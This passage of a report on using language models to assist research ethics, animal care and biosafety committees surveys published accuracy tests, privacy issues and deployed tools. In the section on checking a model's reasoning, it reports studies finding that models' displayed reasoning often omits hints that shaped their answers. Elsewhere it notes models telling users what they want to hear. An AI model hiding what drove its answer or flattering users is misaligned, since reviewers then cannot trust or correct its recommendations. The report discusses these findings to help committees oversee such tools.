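| Research on any medicine | 272 of 282 | 88 of 192 |
| Improving future trials | 265 of 277 | 144 of 148 |
| Any other restriction on reuse | 10 of 108 | 337 of 380 (no restriction) |

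The last row is the most worrying for a committee. Across all rounds, the system caught only 10 of 108 forms with restrictive wording. Its accuracy on this question was 71.1%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 77.9%. Accuracy rose to 83.7% in the last round, but nearly all of that score came from forms with no restrictions, since the system caught so few. Amugongo and colleagues point out that restrictions have no standard phrasing and that human reviewers also find them hard to spot.

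Almost half of the errors came from forms that did not address the question. The system answered "yes" or "no" anyway and supported each answer with a real extract from the form, so a reviewer who checks only that the quotation exists would miss these errors. Better searching might not have helped much. A 15-page form is probably about 10,000 tokens long, and the system retrieved at least five passages of up to 2,000 tokens each, so for shorter forms the model must often have received most of the text and misread it.

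Only 186 of the 488 forms (38%) had all 21 answers right. If the errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 10% (0.896 to the power of 21). The errors were instead concentrated in certain forms, and accuracy varied widely by country. The system got every answer right for 32 of 39 Polish forms, but for only 6 of 51 from South Korea and 1 of 15 from Japan, so the overall average would be of little use to a board in Seoul.

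These results may also overstate the system's performance somewhat. In the second stage, the experts, who were also co-authors, decided on the correct answers while comparing them with the system's output, which could have influenced their decisions. Processing took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a manual review, but a person still has to check the result. Amugongo and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, though a board should test it on forms with unusual restrictions before relying on it.

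### What a model learns from old decisions

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect a model trained on a board's own records to be more accurate than a general one and better suited to local conditions. They also suggest this would partly answer the worry that models lack empathy, because the records contain examples of human empathy and judgement.

The claim about local conditions is convincing for conditions that are written down, such as a state law or a hospital policy, but weaker for those that aren't. Hosseini and colleagues note that a biosafety plan suitable for one institution may be completely inappropriate for another, and old protocols won't show that an experienced laboratory manager left last month. The claim about empathy is the weakest of the three, because a decision letter lists the changes the board wants but probably won't include the story about a frightened relative that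 persuaded the members to ask for them.

A more serious difficulty is that the records rarely show whether a decision was right. Developers of a model that reads scans for cancer can check its answers against biopsies. A board seldom gets a comparable result, and Seah asks in the interview how often anyone has traced harm to a board's action or inaction. A mistaken approval therefore looks the same in the training data as a sound one. If a board spent ten years accepting studies that excluded people who don't speak English, the model would learn to accept such exclusions. Validation against past decisions wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that flagged the exclusion would be marked wrong.

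Porsdam Mann and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend tests for bias and regular audits. Seah prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent", because a board must be free to depart from an earlier decision, and would attach a warning to biased decisions that stay in the database. These warnings would work much better with retrieval, where the warning can accompany the decision, than with fine-tuning, which spreads the influence of each decision across the model's weights. Seah also argues that a model's bias is easier to correct than a person's, since developers can monitor the output and retrain the model, but this is true only of bias that somebody has noticed.

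The feedback step has a related flaw. It uses the board's final decision to correct the model, but members may have read the model's report before deciding. Suppose the model recommends expedited review for 100 studies, and members working alone would have sent 20 of them to the full board. After seeing the recommendations, they send only 8. The audit then shows 92% agreement, though members working alone would have agreed only 80% of the time, and the next round of training treats the 12 recommendations they would have rejected as correct. Over several rounds, the model would increasingly learn from its own earlier output.

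This is an argument about the design, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be at a real board. A fairly easy remedy would be for members to record their decisions on a random sample of studies before seeing the model's, and for developers to use only those studies for audits and training.

### Can a reviewer check the model's reasoning?

Many recent models display their reasoning before they answer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues see this as the main way to make a review assistant explainable, because a reviewer could follow the steps and find the faulty one. The reviewer can only do this if the displayed reasoning includes whatever produced the answer.

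The reasoning a model displays often omits what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the types of hint, it was lowest, at 35.5%, for "consistency" hints, which referred to an earlier answer. A past decision that a review assistant retrieves from the archive is a similar kind of hint. The assistant might recommend expedited review because the board chose it for a similar study in 2022, but give the low risk of blood tests as its reason.

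What a reviewer sees also depends on which text the product displays. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined the models' reasoning and final answers separately. When a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in another 11.8%. The study relied on keywords, and those for consistency hints included "consistent", which can easily appear by chance. Young warns that the choice of measurement method alone can shift such results by up to 30 percentage points.

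The exact rates are therefore uncertain, and exam questions differ from ethics reviews, but other research supports the general finding. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the evidence that displayed reasoning can be unfaithful as "by now extensive", though it notes that reasoning models do better than others. Seah now warns boards not to treat displayed reasoning as a panacea, though it can still help a reviewer spot an invented fact or a logical error.

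A board can test whether an old decision influenced the model's recommendation by removing that decision from the retrieved documents, running the same protocol again several times, and checking whether the recommendation changes. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its recommendation.

### Who else could see the submission?

All three committees handle information that could cause harm if it leaked. An IRB submission may name the participants' tribal community or institution, which the published paper will leave out to protect them. An IACUC protocol can give the room numbers where animals live, the staff assigned to them and the timing of procedures. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a leak could endanger researchers, because animal research programmes already face active threats. An IBC submission may describe how a laboratory plans to alter a pathogen.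 Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) also lists biosafety information among the material that AI tools could expose.

Anyone who pastes such a document into a public chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or use it for training, unless a contract prevents this. The Chat-IRB design increases the risk because it needs the board's archive as well as the current submission. Boehringer's system avoided permanent storage by holding each consent form in memory and clearing it before processing the next, but a board that wants to search its past decisions has to store them.

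A review assistant also has to control who can search its stored documents. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest letting researchers screen their own drafts with the same tool, but a researcher's question should not bring up a competitor's unpublished protocol. Access settings can prevent this for retrieved documents but not for text used in fine-tuning, which the model may sometimes reproduce for any user.

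Local hosting means running the model on the institution's own computers, so submissions don't have to go to an outside company and the institution decides how long to keep them. But Hosseini and colleagues warn that even an internal system can store sensitive details in temporary files or logs, or expose them in a leak. They add that the cost of expertise, computing power and maintenance can cancel out the savings that made AI attractive. Seah told Kusterbeck that some US IRB offices consist of one person, who is unlikely to have time to maintain a server. A shared system for all three committees, run by the university's IT department, would be more realistic.

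An institution may also have to settle for a weaker model. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a systematic review, used two locally run Llama models to screen titles and abstracts. One found 67.5% of the relevant studies and the other 80%, too low for either to exclude papers on its own. Screening abstracts is a different task from ethics review, and stronger open models have since appeared, so a board would have to test whichever model its computers can run.

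The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has a secure platform that gives staff access to OpenAI and Anthropic models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to UC Tech News' *The UCSF Versa AI Tiger Team Wins the Gold AI Impact Award*. Users pay for any use beyond a set allowance. Using cloud services is much less work than running a model locally, but the university has to rely on its suppliers to protect the data.

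### Which systems are in use?

By late 2026, no university or commercial board appears to have announced a system that follows all six steps. The tools in use are simpler, and several serve applicants rather than the committee.

Northeastern University gives researchers a prompt they can use with Claude, a general model, to check their documents before submitting them. Appalachian State University's proofreading tool runs on OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure service. Administrators without technical training can edit its instructions, so the IRB office can correct a recurring mistake without waiting for a programmer. The tool is for drafting only and doesn't replace the board's review.

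Other universities have run trials. Morningstar's *AI & IRB Administration* describes how the University of Texas at Arlington started with a small proof of concept in an office that handles about 700 submissions a year with three and a half staff. UCSF worked with Huron, which supplies its IRB software, on an AI layer for that system. *AI your IRB* (Tecklenburg, 2025) describes a proof of concept that checks determinations, completes checklists and flags compliance gaps for studies under Food and Drug Administration rules. The eventual aim is to review the whole application before the researcher submits it.

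Commercial boards advertise AI more prominently, though it isn't always clear what the AI does. WCG's chief executive told Clinical Trials Arena that AI powers the platform its review system runs on, but mostly described better communication, faster document handling and less manual data entry. Advarra, whose IRB oversees more than half of all industry trials, began moving clients to a new submission system in 2026. In *The Next Generation of CIRBI, the Technology Powering Advarra's IRB*, Peterson (2026) presents the system as a foundation for future AI workflows, and the company promises that people will always make the ethical decisions.

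Univo IRB makes the strongest claims. Its OneVerse platform flags complex or ambiguous issues for board members, and the company reports that early clients have cut average turnaround times by up to 60%. That figure is the best case and comes from a press release. Critics in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) worry that commercial boards may put efficiency first. A client could easily compare turnaround times, but would need a separate test to find out whether the faster reviews catch as many problems, perhaps using old protocols with errors planted in them.

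## How well do language models find problems in studies on people?

Language models have scored from 12% to 100% in published tests on research ethics documents. Much of this spread arises because the tests measure three tasks: extracting what a document says, checking it against a list, and judging whether the study is acceptable.

Reviewing the geriatrician's sleep trial involves three kinds of task. Finding the dose in the protocol is extraction, and anyone can verify the answer on the page. Determining whether the consent form explains how to withdraw, as the rules require, is checking, and the model has to notice if the explanation is missing. Deciding whether the risk of falls is acceptable for people over 80 is judgement, and no passage in the protocol can settle it. Most of the published numbers concern extraction and checking, but a model that extracts well may still judge badly.

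### Extracting what a document says

In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, researchers at Hokkaido University tested only extraction, using a mock protocol that Japan's health ministry had published for training reviewers. The protocol describes a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab in patients with no standard treatment left. The team wrote four sets of instructions: one for the study's objectives and background, one for its design, and two for its risks and benefits, as stated in the protocol and in the consent form. They ran each set ten times on GPT-4 and ten times on the newer GPT-4o, and one researcher compared every output with the original.

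GPT-4o described the objectives and background with full accuracy in 8 of 10 runs, and GPT-4 did so in 3 of 10. The other runs had only minor discrepancies, and both models got everything else right every time. With so few runs, the P value for the gap between 8 and 3 is about .07, so the true difference between the models may be smaller. All the runs used the same protocol, so they show how consistent each model is on that protocol but give very little evidence of how it would do on others.

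The models also had human help in getting perfect scores for risks and benefits, because the detailed instructions told them which numbered sections to read. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o to act as an IRB reviewer and extract the benefits to participants, it listed three to eight, compared with exactly two each time under the detailed instructions. The extra items included the protection of personal information and compensation for health risks, which are safeguards rather than benefits. A board that accepted the longer list would weigh the trial's risks against benefits the trial doesn't offer.

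The models also made smaller errors, such as sometimes shortening "trastuzumab BS", a biosimilar (a close copy of the original drug), to "trastuzumab", which is a different product. ChatGPT also had difficulty reading PDF files that had complicated layouts or contained text as images, and converting them to Word helped. An office that receives scanned forms would need to test for this problem.

### Checking a document against a list

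The British study *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared three models on six clinical trial applications. The models read the participant information sheets, which tell people what a trial involves, and answered 32 standard queries based on guidance from the UK's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers assessed the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

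| Model | Answers rated "very good" | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6% | 7.2 minutes |
| ChatGPT-4o | 56.7% | 13.6 minutes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 45.2% | 23.3 minutes |

Claude also found the most departures from the guidance and had the fewest hallucinations. Some queries were purely clerical, such as listing undefined abbreviations or spellings that weren't British. Others asked the model to find and copy out a section, such as the one on risks. Several supplied standard wording on data protection and asked the model to underline every difference.

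None of the queries tested whether the information in a section was true or complete. If the risks section of the sleep trial's information sheet listed headaches and a dry mouth but left out falls, a model could answer the query about risks perfectly without identifying the omission.

In a harder test, Ding, Shi and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), in *Mirror*, used 100 real ethics applications with the identifying details removed. Experts had marked which rules each application broke and where. The researchers first asked general models to assess the applications directly, then ran the same models inside a program that supplied the rules.

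The program stores each rule in four parts: a condition, the person it applies to, a word such as "must" or "may", and an action. One rule for the sleep trial might be "if a participant cannot give consent, the researcher must obtain it from a legal representative". The program identifies the type of study and the people involved, then selects every rule that could apply to them. For each rule, it searches the application for 20 relevant passages and narrows these to five. The model reads the rule and the five passages, decides whether the application complies, and gives its reasons.

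Ding and colleagues report recall, the share of real problems that the system flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real problems.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 15% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 18% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the rules | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B with the rules | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 with the rules | 63% | 68% |
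| Mirror (Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, with the rules) | 94% | 76% |

The exact percentages for GPT-4.1 and Mirror are consistent with a total of 144 violations. If that is the total, GPT-4.1 alone raised 100 flags, 22 of them correct, and missed 122 violations, while Mirror raised 178 flags, 136 of them correct, and missed 8.

GPT-4.1 alone did roughly what a chatbot does when an IRB office pastes in a protocol and asks what is wrong with it. Giving the same model the rules one at a time quadrupled its recall without further training, so a small office could gain a lot before paying for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then raised the small Qwen model's recall from 55% to 94%. However, Ding and colleagues built the training material, the rules and the test themselves, and nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the result. They also note that most of the 100 applications were for fairly standard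 life-science studies, with few high-risk trials or sensitive social research.

Even a model that scored better at checking protocols against rules would miss some problems. A rule can require researchers to minimise risk, but probably no rule states the right starting dose of a new sleep drug for a 75-year-old. Recognising a wrong dose takes a pharmacologist, or a model with enough pharmacological knowledge to flag a plan that breaks no specific rule.

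### What would these percentages mean for an office?

Suppose an IRB receives 200 protocols in a year and 10 of them have a serious flaw. It buys a tool with 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which means that the tool also flags one in ten of the sound protocols. The year's results would be as follows:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Cleared | 2 | 171 | 173 |
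| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 flagged protocols have a serious flaw, so the tool's precision is 30%. This may seem surprisingly low for a tool that is right about 80% of the flawed protocols and 90% of the sound ones. The reason is that sound protocols are so common that even a small share of them outnumbers the flawed ones. If *p* is the share of protocols with a flaw, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

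precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. At Appalachian State, more than 80% of applications need some edit, so a tool that flagged those applications with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 97%. A trial that counts every typing error and missing date can therefore make a tool look far more reliable than it would be for the rare flaw that could injure someone.

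Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it was for restrictions in consent forms. The tool is right about 179 of the 200 protocols (89.5%), but a program that cleared every protocol would be right about 95% of them and miss all 10 flaws.

A tool with low precision can still be worth using. If it takes 20 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the 19 in this example take a little over six hours a year. Most boards would gladly spend that time to find eight serious flaws. The two flawed protocols among the 173 that the tool cleared are more worrying. If the full board reads them as usual, it still has a chance to find the flaws. But if the office gives cleared protocols a shorter review, two dangerous studies get less attention than they would have without the tool. Members who read them in full may also read less carefully after a clean result.

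Recall also doesn't measure how much a tool adds to what people already find. If the board's members would catch eight of the ten flaws by themselves, a tool that catches the other two helps them find all ten, but one that misses the same two adds nothing except perhaps some speed. Researchers can tell which is true only by having people and models review the same protocol and comparing which flaws each finds.

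### Judging whether a study is acceptable

Two early studies by the same researchers gave language models tasks that required both checking and judgement. *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2024) summarises the first study for a general audience. In that study, four language models answered questions about seven validated case studies. The questions covered who could take part, whether participants were vulnerable, what the consent document should disclose, how the risks compared with the benefits, and whether a placebo was justified.

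The four models gave much the same answers on most points. With a single prompt, however, they did less well in some cases on questions central to the board's work, such as whether the placebo was suitable, what could harm participants and how to reduce the risk. Using several prompts produced better answers. This helps a member who already suspects a problem with the placebo, but someone has to notice that the first answer is weak before asking again. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan also describe combining several very specific prompts. An office could write such a series in advance and use it for every protocol, but the series would have to include the questions relevant to each protocol's problems.

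The researchers also asked the models to write consent documents for the seven cases. Every document contained the basic elements, but common faults included using jargon and not stating potential risks.

The American Dental Association's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes the researchers' second study, which gave three AI platforms ten case studies about the work of an IRB. According to the article, the platforms effectively identified breaches of good clinical practice, conflicts of interest, vulnerable groups and gaps in a board's written procedures, and gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review. Most of this is checking, since each answer depends on a published guideline. The association gives no error rates, so "effectively" could mean that the platforms missed one problem in ten or one in four.

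A model can raise the right topic but say too little about it to be useful. In *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 about invented medical studies and had experts verify the answers. The model raised the difficulty of consent for people with dementia or mental illness, the invasiveness of procedures and the side effects of using drugs for unapproved purposes. It offered no specific measures for participants' psychological needs, and the paper describes some answers as extreme, superficial or repeated. In the sleep trial, a board could require weekly balance tests, but advice to "take care with vulnerable participants", though correct, would give it almost nothing to act on.

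The most detailed comparison of people and models, *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, covers a single proposal, a plan to collect YouTube and TikTok posts about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. The proposed study would examine how the language of these posts had changed since 2020, and an IRB had already approved it as exempt. Two ethicists with doctorates in philosophy reviewed the proposal, which was about 1,700 words long. The free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times with nearly the same instructions.

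All twelve reviews raised bias in the data, the privacy of individuals and the vulnerability of children. They differed on the other issues:

| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5 runs) | Claude (of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Unfair choice of subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The platforms' own rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
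| Whether the methods fit the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is research on human subjects at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflicts of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The figures here for the plan to share findings come from the paper's text. Those in its table are different and, unlike these, don't match the reported average of 7.6 issues per review for each model.

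The two ethicists together raised twelve issues. The ten machine-written reviews collectively covered ten of these, but the average review covered only about six, so a researcher who ran a model once could expect to see about half of what the ethicists found. Running it several times finds more of the issues but leaves the researcher with more repetition to read through.

The instructions explain some of the agreement. They listed common categories such as privacy, vulnerable populations and scientific validity, and each of the three issues that everyone raised falls under one of them. The platforms' rules, harm to the research team and the environmental cost of AI were not on the list. One ethicist raised all three, while the ten machine-written reviews mentioned them three times in total. But eight of the ten reviews mentioned harm to the community, which was also missing from the list.

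The other ethicist asked whether collecting public posts counted as research on human subjects. An IRB office has to settle this early, because the answer determines whether the rules apply. None of the ten machine-written reviews raised the question, though all of them discussed the reasons for not seeking consent, which matter to the IRB only if the rules apply.

Most of the machine-written reviews mentioned data security and a plan for sharing the findings, but neither ethicist mentioned either. Asking about a sharing plan is useful when the posts come from children whom readers might identify. The point about data security is harder to assess because the proposal already promised secure storage. The comments may have been requests for more detail or just standard advice.

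Hey and colleagues conclude that researchers could benefit from such reviews now, especially while they are still planning a study. That seems right for an applicant, who can easily ignore a weak suggestion. For a committee, the number of issues the models raised matters more. Both models most often raised eight, though Hey and colleagues point out that a good ethics review might raise none. They suspect that the number reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the problems in the proposal. If so, a model would probably raise about eight issues even with a protocol that has no problems.

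Besides checking rules, Mirror has a second mode that imitates a full committee. Programs play a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist, a life scientist, a specialist in the field and a member of the public. Each reviews the proposal on its own, then questions a program playing the lead researcher. Another program, the "ethics secretary", collects the concerns that remain.

Ding and colleagues tested Mirror, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten proposals that senior ethics experts had invented to contain problems no rule would catch, and they describe the results for two. The first was a study of an inherited disease in families. Mirror's review noted that genetic tests might reveal that a child's supposed father was not the biological one, and that the proposal had no plan for this. The reviews from GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek model covered only the usual concerns about consent, privacy and data. The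 second was a trial of a traditional herbal formula, which GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek model passed without major concerns. Mirror's review included the question of whether each ingredient had been tested for toxicity in the patients who would take it.

Both questions would be useful to a human board, but two selected examples don't show how often the simulated committee finds such problems or how many pointless concerns it raises. In the committee's debates, a program plays the lead researcher. It couldn't explain how the team would handle unexpected findings about parentage, though a real researcher might have had an answer that wasn't in the proposal.

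### Why is there no answer key?

Ding and colleagues gave no scores for the simulated committee because nobody had a list of correct answers. The Hokkaido team had the same problem. The ministry's training materials included mock reviews by experts, but nobody had established that those reviews were correct, so the team compared the models' output only with the text of the protocol.

Committees often disagree with one another, which makes their decisions an unreliable standard for testing a model. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* covers sites in lower- and middle-income countries that sought approval for the same international study, called PARITY. Of the 62 sites with data on the level of review, 47 needed approval from the full board and 15 did not. Of the 60 sites with data on consent, 44 had committees that waived it and 16 had committees that required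 it.

These figures give a rough human baseline. The committees at two randomly chosen sites would differ on the level of review about 37% of the time and on consent about 40% of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from differences in national law, so committees under a single set of rules would probably agree more often. The disagreement may also have affected which sites took part, since 82% of participating sites had permission to waive consent, compared with 47% of those that did not participate.

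Experts can disagree about risk even when they read the same text. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, a panel of IRB experts commented on a template application for research that uses only existing records. One noted that a conservative institution might consider a database of sensitive, identifiable information more than minimal risk, while another institution would see only minimal risk in gathering the data. After reading the other experts' anonymous comments, one member wrote, "I'm surprised at how many respondents had no concerns." The two ethicists who reviewed the Sephora proposal also had only three of their twelve issues in common.

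Committees agree more readily on easier studies. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 hospitals sought approval for the same protocol for a study of how to improve care. All 14 received it without changes to the protocol or the consent form, and 13 had done their own review. So a test of simple studies would have a fairly reliable answer key, but it would leave out the cases where a board most needs help.

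This limits what a score for agreement can mean. A model that disagreed with a committee might have made a mistake, or it might have agreed with the committee at another hospital. A consent form that omits a known risk of death is still wrong at any hospital, and a test could fairly count failing to flag it as an error. But no test can mark the board's trade-off between falls and sleep as right or wrong.

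### Would current models do better?

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these tests. Even the tests published in 2026, by Ding and colleagues and by Amugongo and colleagues, used GPT-4.1. Nobody appears to have published a test of late-2026 models on protocols for research on people.

Current chatbots would probably find more problems than the models that *Mirror* tested on 100 real applications. Most leading models now reason before they answer, but Ding and colleagues had every model in that test answer without doing so. Their results on a separate set of thousands of questions about research ethics hint at how much better a reasoning model might do. On the questions about ethics review and its regulations, GPT-4.1 answered 62% correctly and Mirror's own specially trained model 66%, while DeepSeek-R1, a larger general model that reasons before it answers, scored 82%. The researchers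 did not test DeepSeek-R1 on the applications, so the 15% recall of GPT-4.1 alone is a poor guide to what a current chatbot would find.

Newer models have likely improved more at some tasks than at others. Extraction was already good and should now be close to perfect on clean documents. Checking should improve too, but Amugongo and colleagues' system found very few of the forms with unusual restrictions, so a board should test a new model on that kind of wording. It is harder to guess whether newer models still find eight problems in everything they review. An office could get a first idea in an afternoon by giving a model ten old protocols that passed review easily and later ran without trouble, then counting the serious concerns it raises.

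## Do they work for animal and biosafety review?

There is much less evidence for animal and biosafety committees than for boards that review research on people. It includes a university's test of models that screen animal protocols for common errors, and a small early test of chatbots that draft a welfare document. There is less evidence for biosafety committees than for animal committees.

### Screening animal protocols at Pittsburgh

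In *AI for IACUC* (2025), Vasquez, DeRicco, Yates and Cunningham at the University of Pittsburgh tested OpenAI and Gemini models as a first screen for animal protocols. The models looked for common errors, and human experts then reviewed every protocol for more complex regulatory, clinical and ethical problems that the models could miss. According to Hosseini and colleagues, average precision was 80% or higher, meaning that on average at least four in five flags pointed to a real error. The models had trouble reading and comparing tables, including those that classify pain and distress or list types of drugs and chemicals.

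The geriatrician's sleep drug shows why these tables are hard. Before it reached people, a laboratory might have tested it in rats with electrodes implanted to record their sleep. US protocols sort procedures by the pain they cause. According to ConductScience, a supplier's website, category D covers pain that drugs relieve, while category E covers pain that researchers leave untreated because the drugs would compromise the study. Category E requires a written justification.

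Suppose one table puts the implant surgery in category D, and another, four pages later, lists an anaesthetic for the operation but only a sedative for the days after it. A sedated rat may lie still while in pain. To catch the mistake, a model has to match the two rows and identify the sedative as one that doesn't relieve pain. If the software has turned both tables into plain text, the model may be unable to match each drug to its procedure.

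Precision alone doesn't show how many errors a screen leaves for people to find. Suppose a set of protocols contains 200 common errors. A system that raises 100 flags, 80 of them correct, misses 120 errors, while one that raises 225 flags, 180 of them correct, misses only 20. Both have a precision of 80%. Hosseini and colleagues report no recall for the Pittsburgh models, so their precision figure would fit either system.

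The university has since built a pre-review tool with Huron, the software company that also worked with UCSF. The tool helps investigators strengthen their protocols before formal review, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *ORP FY2026 Annual Report* (2026). Using it at this stage seems sensible, because the committee may still find problems the tool missed.

### Drafting a score sheet

Staff use a score sheet to judge an animal's condition during an experiment. It lists signs of illness, scores each for severity, and sets the totals at which staff must act. The humane endpoint is the point at which they must end the animal's suffering, often by killing it. Berce (2024), in *Artificial intelligence generated clinical score sheets*, tested whether three chatbots could draft such a sheet. The work dates from late 2023, and newer models have since replaced all three.

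In five separate conversations with each chatbot, Berce explained what a score sheet is, then asked for one for mice with colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. A sheet earned one point each for including weight loss, stool consistency, visible blood in the stool, severity levels that suited the disease, and guidelines for intervening. Out of a possible 25 points, ChatGPT-4 scored 21, Google Bard 17 and ChatGPT-3.5 only 6.

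This scoring is generous. A chatbot earns three of the five points for naming the right signs and the fifth for including guidelines, whether or not they are safe. One of ChatGPT-4's sheets set the humane endpoint at a total of 10 or more, which Berce calls unrealistic because a mouse that ill should not still be in an experiment. If a sheet rated the three signs from 0 to 4, a mouse with the worst weight loss (4), the worst diarrhoea (4) and slight bleeding (1) would score 9 and stay in the study.

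Berce recorded no hallucinations for ChatGPT-4. Those recorded for the other two chatbots were stray code labels and tables split into pieces, which are much easier to notice than a bad threshold in a tidy table. The thresholds also varied from run to run, so two laboratories using the same prompt could have let equally sick mice suffer for different lengths of time.

Berce recommends treating these sheets as first drafts for a veterinarian to correct. A current model would probably do better with colitis in mice, which researchers have described in detail. A less common disease with subtler signs would be a harder test.

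### What an animal committee has to weigh

Even if the rat protocol contains no errors, the committee has to consider whether the experiment should use rats at all. The 3Rs are, in order of priority, replacement, reduction and refinement. In this study, replacement might mean using human liver cells to measure how fast the body breaks down the drug. Reduction might mean sharing data from untreated rats with another laboratory, and refinement might mean better pain relief after surgery.

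Using fewer animals can conflict with reducing each animal's distress. A smaller implant may hurt less but give a weaker signal, so the laboratory needs more rats to get a clear result. In a Swedish study of 47 committee members, some would accept using more animals to spare each one distress, but about a third rejected this trade-off.

The committee may also have to compare harm with benefit. European Union law requires it to weigh the animals' expected suffering against the project's expected outcome, and *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics* explains that a project may be approved only if the two balance out. US rules, by contrast, require the committee to evaluate the science only where it affects animal welfare. The University of Mississippi's *IACUC Protocol Submission Form* nevertheless tells investigators that committees can and should form basic judgements about a project's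 value and design.

Animal ethics committees often do only part of the review expected of them. In *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 studies and found that committees gave refinement the most attention and replacement the least, the reverse of the official order of priority. Members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives, but the records showed only sporadic discussion of them. Committees discussed harms more often and in more detail than benefits, and they talked more about the procedures and the animals' deaths than about pain or the most suffering an animal should endure. Their decision documents gave vague reasons.

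The evidence is limited because six of the 12 studies came from the United States, four of those had the same first author, and seven of the 12 relied on members' self-reports. But the gap between members' accounts and the written records is hard to dismiss, because people have little reason to describe their own work as worse than it is.

Hosseini and colleagues cite this review to support their view that pattern matching can't replicate a committee's judgement. Milford and colleagues didn't study AI, and their findings support only part of that view. Animal committees' records, like those of IRBs, are an unreliable guide to the right answer, but this is a criticism of the committees as well as the models. A model trained on their discussions would probably produce many suggestions about cages and bedding, and far fewer about whether the laboratory needs rats.

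A model might be more useful for the questions that committees tend to skip. Before the meeting, it could check whether the protocol states what benefit the researchers expect, how likely that benefit is, and how much suffering they would allow before stopping the experiment. Members would still have to judge the answers. A model could also search a year of minutes and count how often anyone discussed replacement of animals, and the committee could compare the count with its own impression.

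Sally Robinson, who chairs Britain's Animals in Science Committee, lists similar possible uses in *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), a letter to the responsible minister. They include finding patterns across groups of licences and producing an initial harm-benefit analysis. Robinson stresses that the committee does not yet endorse any of them. The initial analysis seems the riskiest, because it is a value judgement.

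### Could a model improve the search for alternatives?

US researchers who plan a procedure that may cause more than momentary pain must show that they considered alternatives. A thorough literature search meets this requirement, and the lead researcher describes the sources in writing, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Performing Searches for Alternate Procedures*.

Committee members may not be able to tell whether the search was good. US law doesn't require them to have expertise in methods that could replace animals, as Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals*. Researchers must also assure the committee that the study doesn't duplicate earlier work, but members don't have to verify this. Most US institutions now let a single member approve a protocol, so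 it might not get a second reader who knows the field.

Pippin works for an advocacy group, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine. Its news release describes searches for alternatives as rare and inadequate and calls the paper an audit, although the paper is an editorial review of existing literature. However, Milford and colleagues found much the same weakness in committees' own documents, and the problem isn't only American. *Reviewing the Review*, a pilot study of Swedish committees, cites a 1998 government report that found the committees lacked the competence and resources to determine whether alternatives existed and had to rely on what applicants told them.

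A language model could help most with the wording of the search. The sleep laboratory might find nothing if it searches for its type of drug together with "alternative to rats", because a paper on how drugs break down in lab-grown liver cells may never use the word "alternative". A model could suggest the names of methods that might apply, search for each one, and list which of the laboratory's questions each method could answer. A specialist would then have to check the list. Liver cells, for example, can show how fast a drug breaks down but not whether an old animal loses its balance.

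If the model invents a method, someone will discover this when they look for the paper. As in a search for drug risks, wrongly finding nothing is more dangerous, because the applicant then has little reason to look further. Robinson warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that a single false reference could have disastrous consequences if someone used it to justify an approval. The choice of model also matters. In a ranking cited in the letter, hallucination rates ranged from 1 in 200 responses to almost a third.

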